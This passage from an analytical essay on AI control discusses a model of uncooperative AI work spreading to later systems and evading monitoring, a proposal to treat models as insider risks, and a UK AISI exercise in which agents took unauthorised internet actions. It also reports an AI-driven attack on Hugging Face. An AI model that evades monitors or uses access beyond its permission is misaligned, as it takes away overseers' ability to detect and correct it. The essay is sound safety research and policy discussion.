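| 4% leakage, 20% fixed, equal reproduction | 13.8% |
| Half the leakage | 7.4% |
| Uncooperative work reproduces 30% less well | 7.1% |
| Twice as much fixed | 5.7% |
| Half as much fixed | 26.5% |

In the full model, the share of problems that developers fix also changes. Cooperative AI and people build monitoring tools, while uncooperative AI builds ways around them. Systems also become harder to understand as automation grows, even if nobody is trying to hide anything. More uncooperative work leads to more evasion, which leaves more problems unfixed and allows still more uncooperative work.

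Under EleutherAI's central estimates, the uncooperative share settles at about 25%. EleutherAI treats anything above 10% as high risk, though it admits the line is somewhat arbitrary. Halving leakage would bring the share just below 10%, and so would making uncooperative work reproduce about 30% less well. Developers would have to make detection and repair three to six times as effective to get the same result.

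This favours preventing bad tendencies in training over catching them later, which seems to count against Kapoor and Narayanan's preference for control. But the model doesn't include costs, so it can't show which improvement a developer should make first. It also assumes that all fixes depend on noticing the misbehaviour. EleutherAI points out that this leaves out control methods that limit harm even when nobody notices the misbehaviour, such as restrictions on what the AI can reach.

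The result also depends heavily on treating all misbehaviour as if it spread itself to later systems, an assumption that EleutherAI calls crude and that isn't true today. If only a fraction ever does, the uncooperative share stays small. But if a few kinds spread much better than average, the danger could be greater than the model suggests. The model also keeps leakage constant and assumes that nobody slows down or spends more on safety when the problem gets worse. EleutherAI has only weak indirect evidence for several important inputs, including leakage and the advantage of evasion over monitoring. The 25% is therefore a poor forecast, and the model is more useful for identifying which inputs researchers should measure.

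The model also gives a reason to be careful with reassuring trends. Observed misbehaviour usually rises with the true amount, so it gives some warning, but for every safe path in the model there is an unsafe one that looks almost the same. The time to react could also be short. Among the simulated futures that end with more than 20% uncooperative work, a quarter pass that level within about five months of AI doing as much AI development as people do.

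The model predicts that newer audits will find misbehaviour that older audits missed in the same AI model, and EleutherAI found this pattern in the documents Anthropic publishes with its models. Many other theories would predict the same thing, so the finding is weak evidence about whether control can keep up with capability. Running new audits on old models would still be worthwhile because it shows how much the earlier audits missed.

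### Treating models as insider risks

Companies have to decide how much to trust AI before researchers settle these questions. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella (2026) proposes that they treat models like employees with access to important systems. He argues that any capable insider can make mistakes or fall under someone else's influence, even without malicious intent, so a company should assume that a model is already compromised and contain it from the start.

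Nadella wants to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it". Controls on what a model can access should sit outside the model, where it can't change them. An authorised person should be able to stop the model mid-task, and every important action should leave a record that the model can't alter. Nadella also warns against relying on one model to monitor another, since people may understand the monitoring model no better than the one it monitors. These rules are sensible whatever a model's aims are. The advice to use several different models may help less, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

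Containing an agent doesn't reveal what it is doing inside its limits. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that detection has not kept pace with AI's abilities since companies tightened their security after the summer, and that people can't contain or control what they can't see. A UK AISI cybersecurity exercise, described in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026), illustrates the problem. The institute ran the exercise 122 times with several models, and in ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. The closed environment worked as its designers intended, but the agents had more access than they had permission to use.

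Narrower access would probably have prevented those actions, so the incident also supports stricter containment. But an agent needs some access to be useful, and it can misuse whatever access it has. Nadella's records would help only if someone read them promptly, which nobody did in Anthropic's incidents.

### Whether stopping small failures removes useful warnings

*AI control may increase existential risk* suggests that control would mostly prevent medium-sized accidents, which might frighten governments into acting, while doing little against the largest ones. Aviation became much safer partly because fatal crashes forced governments to regulate it. A company that internally stopped an AI's attempt at misbehaviour could tell the public only that its safety systems had worked.

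The public reaction to the attack on Hugging Face supports part of this. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* records that members of Congress sent 23 questions about the summer's incidents and that OpenAI put its largest planned training run on hold. More than 100 companies called for joint defence against AI-driven cyberattacks, but made no binding commitments. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, said in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ajeya Cotra* that the attack "might be the clearest warning shot we ever get". The reaction would probably have been much smaller if OpenAI had quietly blocked the attempt.

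In the discussion below the post, a defender of control replies that only the company could catch the most dangerous plans, such as sabotaging research or running secretly inside the company, because they would never be visible from outside. Less monitoring would therefore mean fewer warnings. The defender also doubts that there would be public accidents before it was too late, though the attack on Hugging Face counts against that. Even so, letting accidents happen is a dangerous way to inform the public, because nobody can choose how large they will be. If governments required companies to report serious attempts that their safeguards stopped, with enough detail for outsiders to judge them, the public could get much of the warning without the damage.
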